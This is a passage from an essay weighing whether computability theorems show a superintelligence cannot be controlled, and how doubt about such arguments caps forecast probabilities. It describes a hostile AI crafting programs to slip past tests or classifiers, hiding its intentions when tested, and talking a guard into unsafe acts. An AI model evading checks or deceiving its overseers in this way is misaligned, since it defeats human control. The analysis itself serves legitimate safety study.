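| Any of these, judged over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes, but sometimes only by spending about that many steps |

Seeing a program perform the forbidden operation proves a violation, but a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may still perform it on the next one. Pérez-Acle uses the halting-to-harm reduction to show that no rulebook can have a certificate for every program that will never perform the operation.

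The other two rules are harder to check, because the gatekeeper cannot always confirm even a violation. Suppose a program publishes less when the secret is 1 than when it is 0. It may be leaking the secret, or it may just be slower when the secret is 1 and catch up later. Similarly, a customer who has waited all day may still get an answer, and the fact that one customer got an answer doesn't show that the next one will.

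All three results follow from a general theorem. Evidence can confirm that programs meet a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour can show that they meet it. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" is such a requirement, but requirements that a program never do something, or always eventually do it, are not. Pérez-Acle advises people who need certainty to phrase their requirements, where they can, as something the program visibly does.

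However long it is, a rulebook that certifies only safe programs leaves out infinitely many others that are also safe, including one about as long as the rulebook itself. Such a rulebook fails to clear some safe programs, but it does not let an unsafe one through.

Pérez-Acle therefore proposes a more modest aim. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Other permitted programs may be on the list or off it, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to decide whether every program is permitted. If O is the set of programs it must admit and P the set of all permitted programs, the list is a set A such that O ⊆ A ⊆ P. Such a list is impossible for his three rules if people insist on admitting everything that is permitted, because then O and P are the same. It can be easy if they need less. For example, if they only need programs that load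 a number and return it, the gatekeeper can easily recognise those.

Some systems in everyday use already work this way. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe. The blockchain Ethereum instead limits the computation in every transaction, so that none can run forever.

Permitting only machines on a list limits usefulness, because the list can exclude safe machines. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very simple kind, using the crudest list, which includes a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The list included no unsafe machines, but it included only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated list could include more of the safe machines, since machines this small can be classified exactly.

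Three questions decide whether his theorems apply to a given system:

1. Does the agent submit code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time?
2. Is the rule about what the program visibly does, as opposed to what its text looks like?
3. Must every verdict rest on evidence that a machine can check?

The impossibility holds if all three answers are yes. If any answer is no, people can avoid it, but they give something up. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can settle every case, but a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program. A ban on certain instructions is easy to enforce, but it excludes useful programs. Without the demand for checkable evidence, people can rely on statistical judgements, which are sometimes wrong. Pérez-Acle also says that he does not claim that deployed agents fail, and that he gives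 no probability of harm.

### Random programs and hostile ones

A worst-case result does not establish how common the bad cases are. Pérez-Acle measured this for one population of 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24, and found that only 1.6% were unsafe. He then tried a crude test that runs each program for a fixed number of steps and passes it if it has not performed the forbidden operation by then.

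With a limit of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length, but the share it missed rose steadily with program length, to 30.2% at the longest. With 16 steps the share rose only to 2.9%, and with 32 steps to 0.2%. A test of 64 steps missed two programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures exclude programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could not establish.

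Most unsafe random programs thus perform the forbidden operation almost immediately. At every program length, at least half of them had done so within six steps. A longer test does not eliminate errors permanently, because at any fixed limit they return as programs get longer. But such errors are rare among random programs, and Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical".

He warns against reading more into the numbers, because random programs are not deployed agents and a different population of programs would give different rates. He also tried a program like the Goldbach version of HaltHarm. It passed every test, up to a million steps, although nobody can currently prove it safe.

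Theoretical work on the halting problem points in the same direction, with similar reservations. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, for one type of machine, a fast procedure gives the right answer for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs grow. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) attributes this kind of success, on machines whose tape has an end, to most random machines soon falling off that end. Success on random programs is therefore little evidence of how well a procedure would judge programs written for a purpose.

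In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay reach a more general result by assuming a probability distribution over running times. This lets them calculate how long to wait before a program that is still running has less than, say, a one-in-a-million chance of ever stopping. The calculation depends on the assumed distribution, and nobody knows the right one for programs that a superintelligence would write.

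People who think control is impossible can reasonably reply that a superintelligence would not write programs at random. If it wanted to get a harmful program past a test, it would look for the rare cases that the test misses. Pérez-Acle agrees that the obstruction is certain for programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. The everyday apps that people trust without proof are a poor guide, because hardly anyone is trying to make them unpredictable. Writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, as CSER notes, but a hostile superintelligence might make that effort.

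However, the reply works much better against some gatekeepers than others. A hostile program may get past a short test, or a trained classifier that judges code by its resemblance to earlier examples. It cannot get past a sound proof-checker, no matter how cleverly it is written, because a false statement has no valid proof. The worst a hostile author can do is submit programs that the checker rejects.

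A proof-checker cannot ensure that people asked it to check the right property. Pérez-Acle notes that his forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm. Kang and Kim observe that a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere without eliminating it. For example, an AI proven never to open a safe might still talk a guard into opening it. This is a serious worry about controlling a superintelligence, but it comes from the difficulty of defining harm, and the undecidability theorems do not show that this difficulty is insurmountable.

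### Finite machines

Another objection is that the halting theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it does not apply to any real computer. A machine with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states. If a deterministic program has run for 2^m steps without doing anything forbidden, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A checker that can run the program for that long can therefore always determine whether it will do anything forbidden.

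This refutes the claim that checking is impossible in principle, but it is little help in practice. A memory of 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, has about 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right, however well designed, must take on the order of 2^m steps on some programs. Such a checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges, or more. Melo and colleagues describe the resulting regress, in which checking one computer requires a much larger one, and checking that one requires one larger still.

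In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the same point with chess. Chess has about 10^44 possible positions, so a finite search would find the best move in each, but nobody can carry it out. He argues that checking even one fixed, finite AI could be this hard in the worst case.

The comparison with chess also supports the view that particular systems may be controllable. Nobody has solved chess, but players know for certain that a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king. They proved this by studying that one kind of position. The finding that checking is infeasible is again a worst-case result, and Pérez-Acle says that we cannot infer from it the average time a checker needs. A builder may be able to choose a design that is easy to check. For finite machines, then, the claim changes from "no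 method exists" to "no feasible method works in every case", and the objection about particular systems applies to both claims.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about a particular system holds only as long as that system stays the same. This is the best reply to the critics, because Yampolskiy's hardest case is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Such a machine might start within the family of systems that has been checked and then change into one outside it.

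Gumbau Mezquita, arguing against Melo and colleagues, accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But he argues that a system that rewrites itself could turn into any of infinitely many others, and that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations.

Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem concerns a single step of self-modification. He considers whether a program keeps the same safety status after its next change, and treats this as a property of the program. If some programs have this property and others lack it, Rice's theorem applies to it as it does to safety, so no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safe version will be followed by another safe version. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate,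 and that such a system is no longer general.

He thinks that using a second AI as a supervisor only moves the problem. If the supervisor is weaker than the AI it watches, it will miss some changes. If it is equally powerful, it needs a supervisor too.

His theorem does not support a conclusion this strong. It rules out an algorithm that works for every self-modifying system, but it does not rule out proofs about particular ones. For example, a translation program might add one word from an approved list to its dictionary every night and never output a word from outside the list. Its makers could prove today that no future version will output an unapproved word, even though the program keeps changing what it computes. Gumbau Mezquita allows for something like this. His theorem may not apply if people limit a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system then loses some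 of its capacity to improve. They can also make it pause after each change until a checker has examined the new version. He also grants that whether a particular deployed system ever goes wrong in this way is an "empirical question" that no universal theorem can answer in advance.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study an automatic gate that accepts or rejects changes an agent proposes to itself. Ideally, the gate would never accept a change that is not an improvement and never reject one that is. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can do both for every possible change. Letting the gate make random choices does not help. Keeping its workings secret makes the failures harder to find but does not remove them.

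Either guarantee is easy to achieve without the other. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A more useful gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. This gate accepts only improvements if the proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many of them.

Moser and colleagues also identify conditions that restore both guarantees. The gate must consider a limited number of candidates and test each for a limited time, and the agent must produce each candidate within a time limit. The gate can then try them all. However, the guarantees apply only to the score on the timed test, which can fail to reflect what people care about.

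For example, suppose that an agent can do 20 tasks, but does all of them too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After ten updates its score has risen to 10, and the gate has correctly approved every step, but the agent can now do only 10 of the 20 tasks, even though nobody was trying to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

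Their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not an automatic procedure of the kind they study. This leaves a role for human oversight, but somebody who can't follow what a superintelligence has changed would contribute little. They also state that their results do not rule out useful gates in restricted settings. Developers could therefore keep a self-improving AI within limits they can check if they accepted slower progress, but they might well refuse, particularly if a competitor was moving faster. That prediction about developers is a strong reason to worry about self-improvement, but it does not follow from the theorems.

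### The chance that the argument applies

The critics do not dispute the theorems, so their objections bear only on the part of A that concerns whether the argument applies to the real case. Whether it applies depends partly on decisions people have not yet made.

The answer to the second of Pérez-Acle's three questions will probably be yes, since people mostly care about what an AI does. The answers to the other two depend on choices, because builders can limit how long programs run, and they or their regulators can accept evidence that falls short of proof. A reader cannot be more confident that all three answers are yes than that any one of them is. Someone who gives a probability of 0.9 to superintelligent systems running code without a fixed time limit can be at most 0.9 confident that the theorem applies to them. A credence of 0.999 would require at least that much confidence in a yes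 to each question.

Yes answers to all three questions would establish that no gatekeeper can correctly sort every program, but they would not establish X, the loss of control within a stated period. A gatekeeper might refuse some safe programs, never reach a decision on others, or make occasional mistakes. X requires two further assumptions, that people will prefer mistakes to refusals and that a mistake will cause them to lose control. Both are plausible, but neither follows from computability theory.

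The critics have shown only that a controllable superintelligence is consistent with the theorems, not that anyone can build one. Today's leading models are not made of components that have been proved safe. The critics' objection also does not address some arguments, such as Landry's about self-sufficient machinery, which does not depend on undecidability.

For the arguments that do depend on it, A is almost certainly true if the conclusion is that no general test can certify every safe AI. But credence in A should be low if the conclusion is that people will lose control of a superintelligence, because the theorems do not imply this loss of control even when all their conditions hold.

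## The view that doubt about the argument caps the probability

The chance that an impossibility argument contains an unnoticed fault puts an upper limit on the credence it can support. Ord and colleagues worked out the arithmetic for the opposite kind of forecast, in which experts conclude that a catastrophe is almost impossible, and it applies here with little change.

### Why a reader cannot simply adopt an expert's figure

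In the example that Ord and colleagues use, a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only P(X given A). To get P(X), the reader also has to consider what happens if the report's argument is unsound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

The reader's probability of X is a weighted average of the figure in the report and the residual probability, which is the chance of X if the argument fails. The first is weighted by the reader's credence that the argument is sound, and the second by their credence that it is not.

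Ord and colleagues then suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. They also suppose that even if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second term, and the first term adds about one in a billion. The reader's probability is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the report was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

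The same holds when experts declare a catastrophe impossible. They have set P(X given A) to 0, but P(X) can still be above 0 because the second term remains. Similarly, a proof that people will certainly lose control of a superintelligence sets P(X given A) to 1, but P(X) can still be well below 1.

Ord and colleagues accept that, with an ordinary estimate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the report overstated the risk. But there is hardly any room below one in a billion, so practically any residual probability will pull the average up. They add that "the situation is symmetric with regard to extremely high estimates", where doubt about the argument pulls the average down because there is hardly any room above 99.999999%.

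The correction matters much less for moderate estimates. If an argument gives X a probability of 90%, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, in which case X has a probability of 20%, the overall probability is 89.93%. Someone who thinks that people will probably lose control of a superintelligence can therefore ignore tiny doubts about the argument, unless they claim a probability such as 99.9999%.

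### The cap

An impossibility argument supports X most strongly if its success would make X certain. P(X given A) is then 1, and the formula gives the highest credence that the argument allows:

P(X) ≤ P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Since P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1, this is the same as:

P(X) ≤ 1 − P(not-A) × P(not-X given not-A)

However good the argument looks, the probability that people will lose control during the stated period can be no higher than 1 minus the probability that the argument fails and people keep control for the whole period.

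The cap can be higher than P(A), the credence in the argument, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. Someone who is 70% sure of the argument can therefore be more than 70% sure of its conclusion. Suppose a friend predicts that a restaurant will close because its landlord is going bankrupt. If the landlord turns out to be rich, the restaurant may still close because the food is terrible. Similarly, even if a superintelligence could be controlled, people might still lose control of it. With a credence of 0.7 in the argument and a 0.5 probability that the conclusion is true if the argument fails, the cap is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85.

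A reader's credence will be below the cap if the argument could succeed without making X certain, as the theorems about programs could. The cap also limits forecasts of extinction through loss of control.

### Theory, model and calculation

The chance that an argument is sound is hard to estimate as a single number, so Ord and colleagues divide the problem into three parts. A risk assessment relies on a theory (general background knowledge), a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations within the model. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers might take Newton's theory of gravity, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the Earth, and then calculate the paths. They also have to decide what to leave out of the model, such as the other planets.

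Ord and colleagues give historical examples of mistakes at each stage:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which generates additional heat.
- **Model:** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but left out a contribution from one kind of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
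- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Theories and models do not have to be exactly right. Ord and colleagues require only that they be *adequate*, meaning that they predict the relevant features of a system as precisely as the task demands. Newton's theory is adequate for asteroids but not for the electrons in an atom. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then:

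P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

The middle term depends on T because a gap in the theory can make the model wrong, as it did for Kelvin. Ord and colleagues treat the calculations as independent of the theory and the model, since someone can calculate correctly using a bad model.

For the halting argument, the theory is the mathematics of computation and the calculation is the chain of steps in the proof. The model is everything that connects these to a real superintelligence. It treats the machine as a program, harm as a yes-or-no property of what the program does, and containment as a procedure that must be right every time. Anyone who uses the argument to predict X must also assume, as part of the model, that a containment procedure with any errors will lead to loss of control.

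Because P(A) is a product, it can never be larger than its smallest factor. Take an impossibility argument that would make X certain if it succeeded, and give it the following numbers, which are purely illustrative. The theory has a probability of 0.999, the calculations have a probability of 0.999, and the residual probability is 0.2. The result then depends on how likely the model is to fit:

| Chance that the model fits | P(A) | Contribution if the argument succeeds | Contribution if it fails | P(X) |
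|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.2 × 0.701 = 0.140 | about 44% |
| 0.95 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.2 × 0.052 = 0.010 | about 96% |

Two people could thus agree about the mathematics and still assign probabilities of 44% and 96%. Better proofs would barely narrow this gap. Even if a computer verified every step and nobody doubted the theory, the 44% would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points.

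### What a string of nines requires

To have a credence of 99.999999% in X, someone must think that there is at most one chance in a hundred million that the argument fails and people keep control. This is the product of two doubts: the doubt about the argument, and the doubt that people would lose control anyway if the argument failed. The larger one of them is, the smaller the other has to be. The table shows the greatest chance of the argument failing that is compatible with some of the published figures, if we read them as credences in X:

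| Credence in X | Residual probability 0.2 | Residual probability 0.9 | Residual probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.999999% | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

Someone who claims 99.9% may reply that the figure already includes the possibility of error. This is consistent with the formula, but it commits the speaker to one of the combinations in the table or something stricter. Yampolskiy might choose the right-hand column, because he thinks nobody has even the beginnings of a control mechanism that would work on a superintelligence. He could then doubt his own impossibility argument quite a lot and still reach 99.9%.

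On this reply, the impossibility argument contributes little to the final probability. Someone with a residual probability of 0.99 would be 99% sure of losing control even after learning that the argument had failed. The argument can add at most one percentage point, and the other 99 need other support, such as evidence about how carefully companies will build these systems. With a residual probability of 0.2, the argument could add as much as 80 points, but it would have to be extraordinarily reliable to justify a final probability close to 1.

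### The same limit on proofs of safety

Doubt limits proofs of safety in the same way. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues examined a way of reasoning they had encountered in the nuclear industry. In the early 1990s, regulators were deciding whether to license the Sizewell B reactor in England. The original plan required the software in its main protection system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, but a review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be good enough. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stronger claim, they could treat the weaker one as simply true.

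To test this reasoning, Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert with confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure is at most y. The expert says nothing else, so a cautious listener assumes the worst that is consistent with this statement. If the expert is right, the probability of failure is exactly y. If the expert is wrong, the system fails every time. The overall probability of failure is then:

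y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with a residual probability of 1. Someone who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 times can conclude only that the overall chance of failure is at most about one in 100. Making y smaller hardly helps, because the bound can never be less than the doubt, x. To support a claim of one in 1,000, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true figure was at most one in 10,000.

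A company with a proof that its superintelligence was safe would face the same problem. If its engineers were 99% confident in the proof, they could not promise less than a 1% risk of disaster without a separate argument about what would happen if the proof was wrong. It would be inconsistent to demand this argument for a safety proof but not for a proof that control is impossible. A flawed safety proof is most damaging if the system is certain to fail, whereas a flawed impossibility proof is most misleading if people were certain to keep control, in which case the cap falls to P(A).

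Experience with ordinary software can greatly reduce the worst-case probability that it will fail. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 uses. Before anyone uses it, the worst-case probability of failure is about one in 95. Bishop and colleagues calculate that this drops to about one in 1,750 after 50 uses without a failure, mainly because a system that has worked 50 times is very unlikely to be one that nearly always fails. However, the tests must resemble real use, and people must be able to recognise every failure. Neither condition would hold for a superintelligence that could tell when people were testing it and hid its intentions until later.

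### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, gives a less mathematical version of the same idea. Suppose a forecasting site builds an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander would be much less confident than that, even if he knew nothing else about the election, because a political scientist gets confused, a programmer leaves a bug in the code, or somebody publishes the results with the candidates switched far more often than once in a billion times. He calls the model's figure the internal level of confidence and the reader's own figure the external level.

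Alexander also argues that strong evidence moved us far from 50%, so any weakness in that evidence takes us back towards it. This is his reply to the objection that a mistake might have made the model's figure too low, perhaps because a bug hid the incumbent's true chance of 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. If a madman said that an angel had given the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance, we would not accept the number on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

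Alexander's most extreme example comes from a creationist website. Its writer calculated that the parts of a living cell had one chance in 10^4,478,296 of coming together at random, and concluded that God almost certainly created the cell. Alexander thinks the arithmetic may well be right, but that the writer mistook the chance that life would form in this one, completely random way for the chance that it would form without God. In Ord's terms, the error was in the model rather than the calculation. The writer needed to add the probability that the calculation "just didn't apply".

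Mathematical proof is the special case in which internal confidence is 100%. Alexander points out that the only reason to doubt a theorem is then that somebody may have made a mistake. An impossibility argument about AI adds doubt about whether the theorem applies.

### Doubts about doubts

David Hume made a similar argument in the eighteenth century. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that people can make mistakes when they apply the infallible rules of mathematics. We therefore have to consider how often our reasoning has failed in the past, and so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Hume noticed that mathematicians act accordingly and do not fully trust a proof when they first discover it. Their confidence grows each time they go over it, grows more when their friends approve, and is greatest when scholars everywhere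 accept it.

Hume went on to argue that if we should doubt our reasoning, we should also doubt our estimate of how reliable it is, then doubt our assessment of that estimate, and so on without end. Each new doubt weakens the original belief, so he concluded that the rules of logic, followed consistently, would lead to "a total extinction of belief". He thought nobody could live like this, because nature forces us to make judgements just as it forces us to breathe, and after a step or two the doubts become too strained to affect us.

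A serious objection to the cap is that if allowing for error once is reasonable, it seems arbitrary not to do it again. If we keep allowing for error, no argument can support any belief.

The regress does not have this effect if we use the whole formula at every step. Suppose the first claim is that an impossibility argument is sound, the second is that the reader judged the first reliably, the third is that the reader judged the second reliably, and so on without end. Suppose also that each claim has a probability of 0.999 if the next one is true. Multiplying 0.999 by itself, as Hume's reasoning suggests, leaves less than 0.0001 after 10,000 steps. But this treats every claim as certainly false whenever the next one is false, and an argument that somebody judged badly may still be sound.

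Suppose, then, that each claim has a probability of 0.2 if the next one is false. With an endless series of such claims, every one of them has the same probability, p, which must satisfy:

p = 0.999 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

The solution is p = 0.2 / 0.201, or about 0.995, so an infinite number of doubts lowers the reader's credence in the argument from 0.999 by less than half a percentage point. Distant doubts hardly matter, since changing a claim twenty-five steps along the series from certainly false to certainly true would move the credence in the first claim by less than half a percentage point.

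Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2017), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, agree that Hume's argument is invalid as it stands. They find that something does shrink to nothing in a repaired version, though not what many readers have taken Hume to mean. They suspect that he conflated two versions because he lacked the formal tools to tell which one was consistent with the laws of probability.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid had already found several weaknesses in the argument without these tools. In his 1785 essay *Reasoning*, he observed that an endless series of shrinking quantities can have a finite sum, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1. He also denied that checking a judgement must weaken it, since testimony becomes more credible when someone examines the witness's character and finds nothing wrong. Above all, Reid thought that a sensible person allows for human fallibility in the first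 judgement, so there is no reason to deduct for it repeatedly. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (Millican 2018) likewise challenges the idea that reason obliges us to keep reflecting on our own reflections.

Reid's advice fits the cap well. P(not-A) is meant to cover every way the argument could fail, including the reader's failure to notice a mistake. A reader unsure whether to set it at one in 50 or one in 200 can choose a value in between and stop.

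Ord and colleagues answer the related complaint that the situation is hopeless because no argument can remove all doubt about itself. They accept that some doubt always remains but reply that a second, independent argument can reduce it. A small remaining doubt is acceptable if it contributes little risk compared with what is at stake.

### Does the method forbid extreme confidence?

People are sometimes right to be extremely confident, and a method that never allowed this would be a bad one. In *Advancing Certainty*, the blogger komponisto (2010) worries that people who try to be rational have become too afraid of overconfidence. Yudkowsky had asked himself whether he could make a million statements as well supported as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, and said he could not. Komponisto thinks this test is misleading because it makes us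 imagine somebody talking for months and getting tired. He suggests imagining instead that we program our model of the world into a computer, which then produces all the estimates in a few seconds.

His main point is that doubt about a model needs justification too. "If you're uncertain, there has to be a reason you're uncertain," he writes, and vague unease isn't one. Pointing out that science has been wrong before isn't enough either. Once we learn why Kelvin was wrong, we can remove that kind of mistake from our thinking, as a programmer fixes a bug, so Kelvin's failure becomes weaker evidence against the next calculation.

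This is a good reason not to invent a large P(not-A) for every argument one dislikes. Other mathematicians' bad proofs are no reason to doubt Turing's theorem, which generations of people have checked. But the doubts about using the theorem to predict a loss of control are more specific. Critics have named the assumptions that may not hold, and Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves marked the uncontrollability result as lacking rigour. Debugging is also of limited use here. Physicists could correct Kelvin's estimate because they discovered radioactivity, which he had not accounted for, but nobody has yet seen how a forecast about superintelligence turned out.

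The method allows extreme confidence in some cases. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's observation that nobody could run a lottery if people were unable to handle probabilities below one in a million. Alexander explains why a lottery is different from his election example. If a billion people enter and Bob has one ticket, we can be 99.9999999% sure that Bob will lose. We may have misunderstood how the lottery works, or someone may have rigged it, but we have no more reason to think that they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. Even if our original reasoning fails, his chance of winning is still about one in a billion. The residual probability in the formula is therefore as extreme as the probability we began with, so doubt about the argument barely changes the result.

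Someone who is nearly certain of disaster could try to use this exception. They could argue that a superintelligence might have any of a billion equally likely goals, only one of which would leave people in control. Keeping control would then be like winning the lottery, and no subtle proof would be necessary. But we know that Bob has one ticket in a billion because we know how lotteries work. Developers try to influence an AI's goals, with uncertain success, and the claim that their efforts make practically no difference is another argument that might be wrong.

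### Dropping a pencil, and doubting the method

Ord and colleagues also consider an objection to their method. If every safety argument leaves some doubt and the stakes are enormous, the method might seem to prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The two risks therefore cancel out, and the method allows us to drop the pencil.

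A similar worry is that people could use the method to dismiss any warning of disaster they found inconvenient. But the cap only lowers credences that are too close to 1. In the example, a reader who thought the model probably did not fit still assigned a 44% probability to losing control, which is a terrible risk by any normal standard. Doubt about an impossibility argument does not justify putting the probability near zero, because that would require a convincing argument that people will keep control, and that argument is open to doubt as well.

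Finally, Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper may be mistaken, but show that this makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the figures in safety reports at face value. In their original example, the reader would then give a weight of 0.9 to the report's figure of one in a billion and 0.1 to one in a million. The average is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

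The same calculation works at the other end of the scale. TechRadar attributed a figure of 99.999999% to Yampolskiy. A reader who thinks the method is probably wrong might give a 90% chance that they should simply accept that figure, and a 10% chance that they should use the more pessimistic of the two illustrative results, 96%. The average is about 99.6%, so even this reader would have to raise the chance of keeping control from one in a hundred million to about one in 250.

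## How reliable such arguments are, singly and together

Nobody has counted how often impossibility arguments about AI turn out to be wrong. The nearest evidence comes from other fields in which people had good reasons to avoid mistakes, and Ord and colleagues collected some of it:

| Kind of work | Error rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.1% to 1% | Estimated share that journals would retract if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones |
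| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% | Results with a flaw, mostly in rounding or copying |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% | Doses that staff got wrong |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% | Spreadsheets in which auditors found errors |

Journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. But most papers get less scrutiny than those in leading journals, and a statistical model that allowed for this estimated the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Ord and colleagues regard this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a journal retracts a paper only if other researchers notice the flaw. Between 1982 and 2002, 62% of retractions were for honest mistakes rather than misconduct.

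The higher rates in the table mostly concern small slips, which often leave a conclusion intact but still matter in long arguments, where a slip can happen at any step. Hospital staff know that a wrong dose can kill, yet they get one or two doses in a hundred wrong. Ord and colleagues doubt that scientists are many orders of magnitude better at arithmetic, and suggest that a reasonable guess for the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation is one in a thousand.

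These rates are only a rough guide to proofs about AI. Suppose an impossibility argument fails as often as biomedical papers deserve retraction, and the residual probability of X if it fails is 0.2. Then even if a successful argument would make X certain, a reader's credence in X is capped somewhere between 99.2% and 99.92%. A credence of 99.9% is allowed only near the top of that range, and 99.99% is too high. Turing's theorem is far more reliable than the average biomedical paper, but the step from it to a forecast about superintelligence has had much less scrutiny than the theorem has.

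### Two arguments that experts accepted

In the late 1990s, some people feared that a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth. Its collisions could conceivably produce a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. In 1999, the physicist Arnon Dar and his colleagues published an analysis that became a key part of the accelerator's safety report. They reasoned that cosmic rays collide in space all the time, and that if those collisions made dangerous strangelets, newly forming stars would absorb some of them and explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. They concluded that the chance of the accelerator producing a dangerous strangelet was below two in a billion for each year of operation.

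Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the figure the argument was meant to support. If the chance per step were one in 1,000, which is their guess for a simple calculation, it would be about 3%.

The argument did have a flaw, which nobody fixed until the accelerator had been running for five years. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters destroyed most planets, every observer would be living on one that had survived so far. After allowing for this, they still put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year. So the conclusion held, although the new figure depends on a complicated model of when planets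 formed, which could also be wrong. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the flaw, because the physicists had misinterpreted their evidence.

Mathematicians can check proofs more thoroughly than physicists can check risk assessments, but they too have accepted flawed proofs. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. He left out one country, coloured the others and then put the missing country back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours, such as red and green, along a chain of connected countries. When the missing country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood produced a map on which either swap worked by itself, but doing both gave two neighbouring countries the same colour.

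Although Kempe's proof was unsound, the four-colour theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. An unsound proof that nobody can control a superintelligence might likewise have a true conclusion, and the residual probability allows for that. But from 1890, when Kempe's error was found, until 1976, mathematicians who believed the theorem had to rely on other evidence, such as the fact that nobody had found a map that needed five colours.

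### What machine checking removes

A computer can now catch mistakes like Kempe's. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to check by reading. People who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four grounds:

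1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
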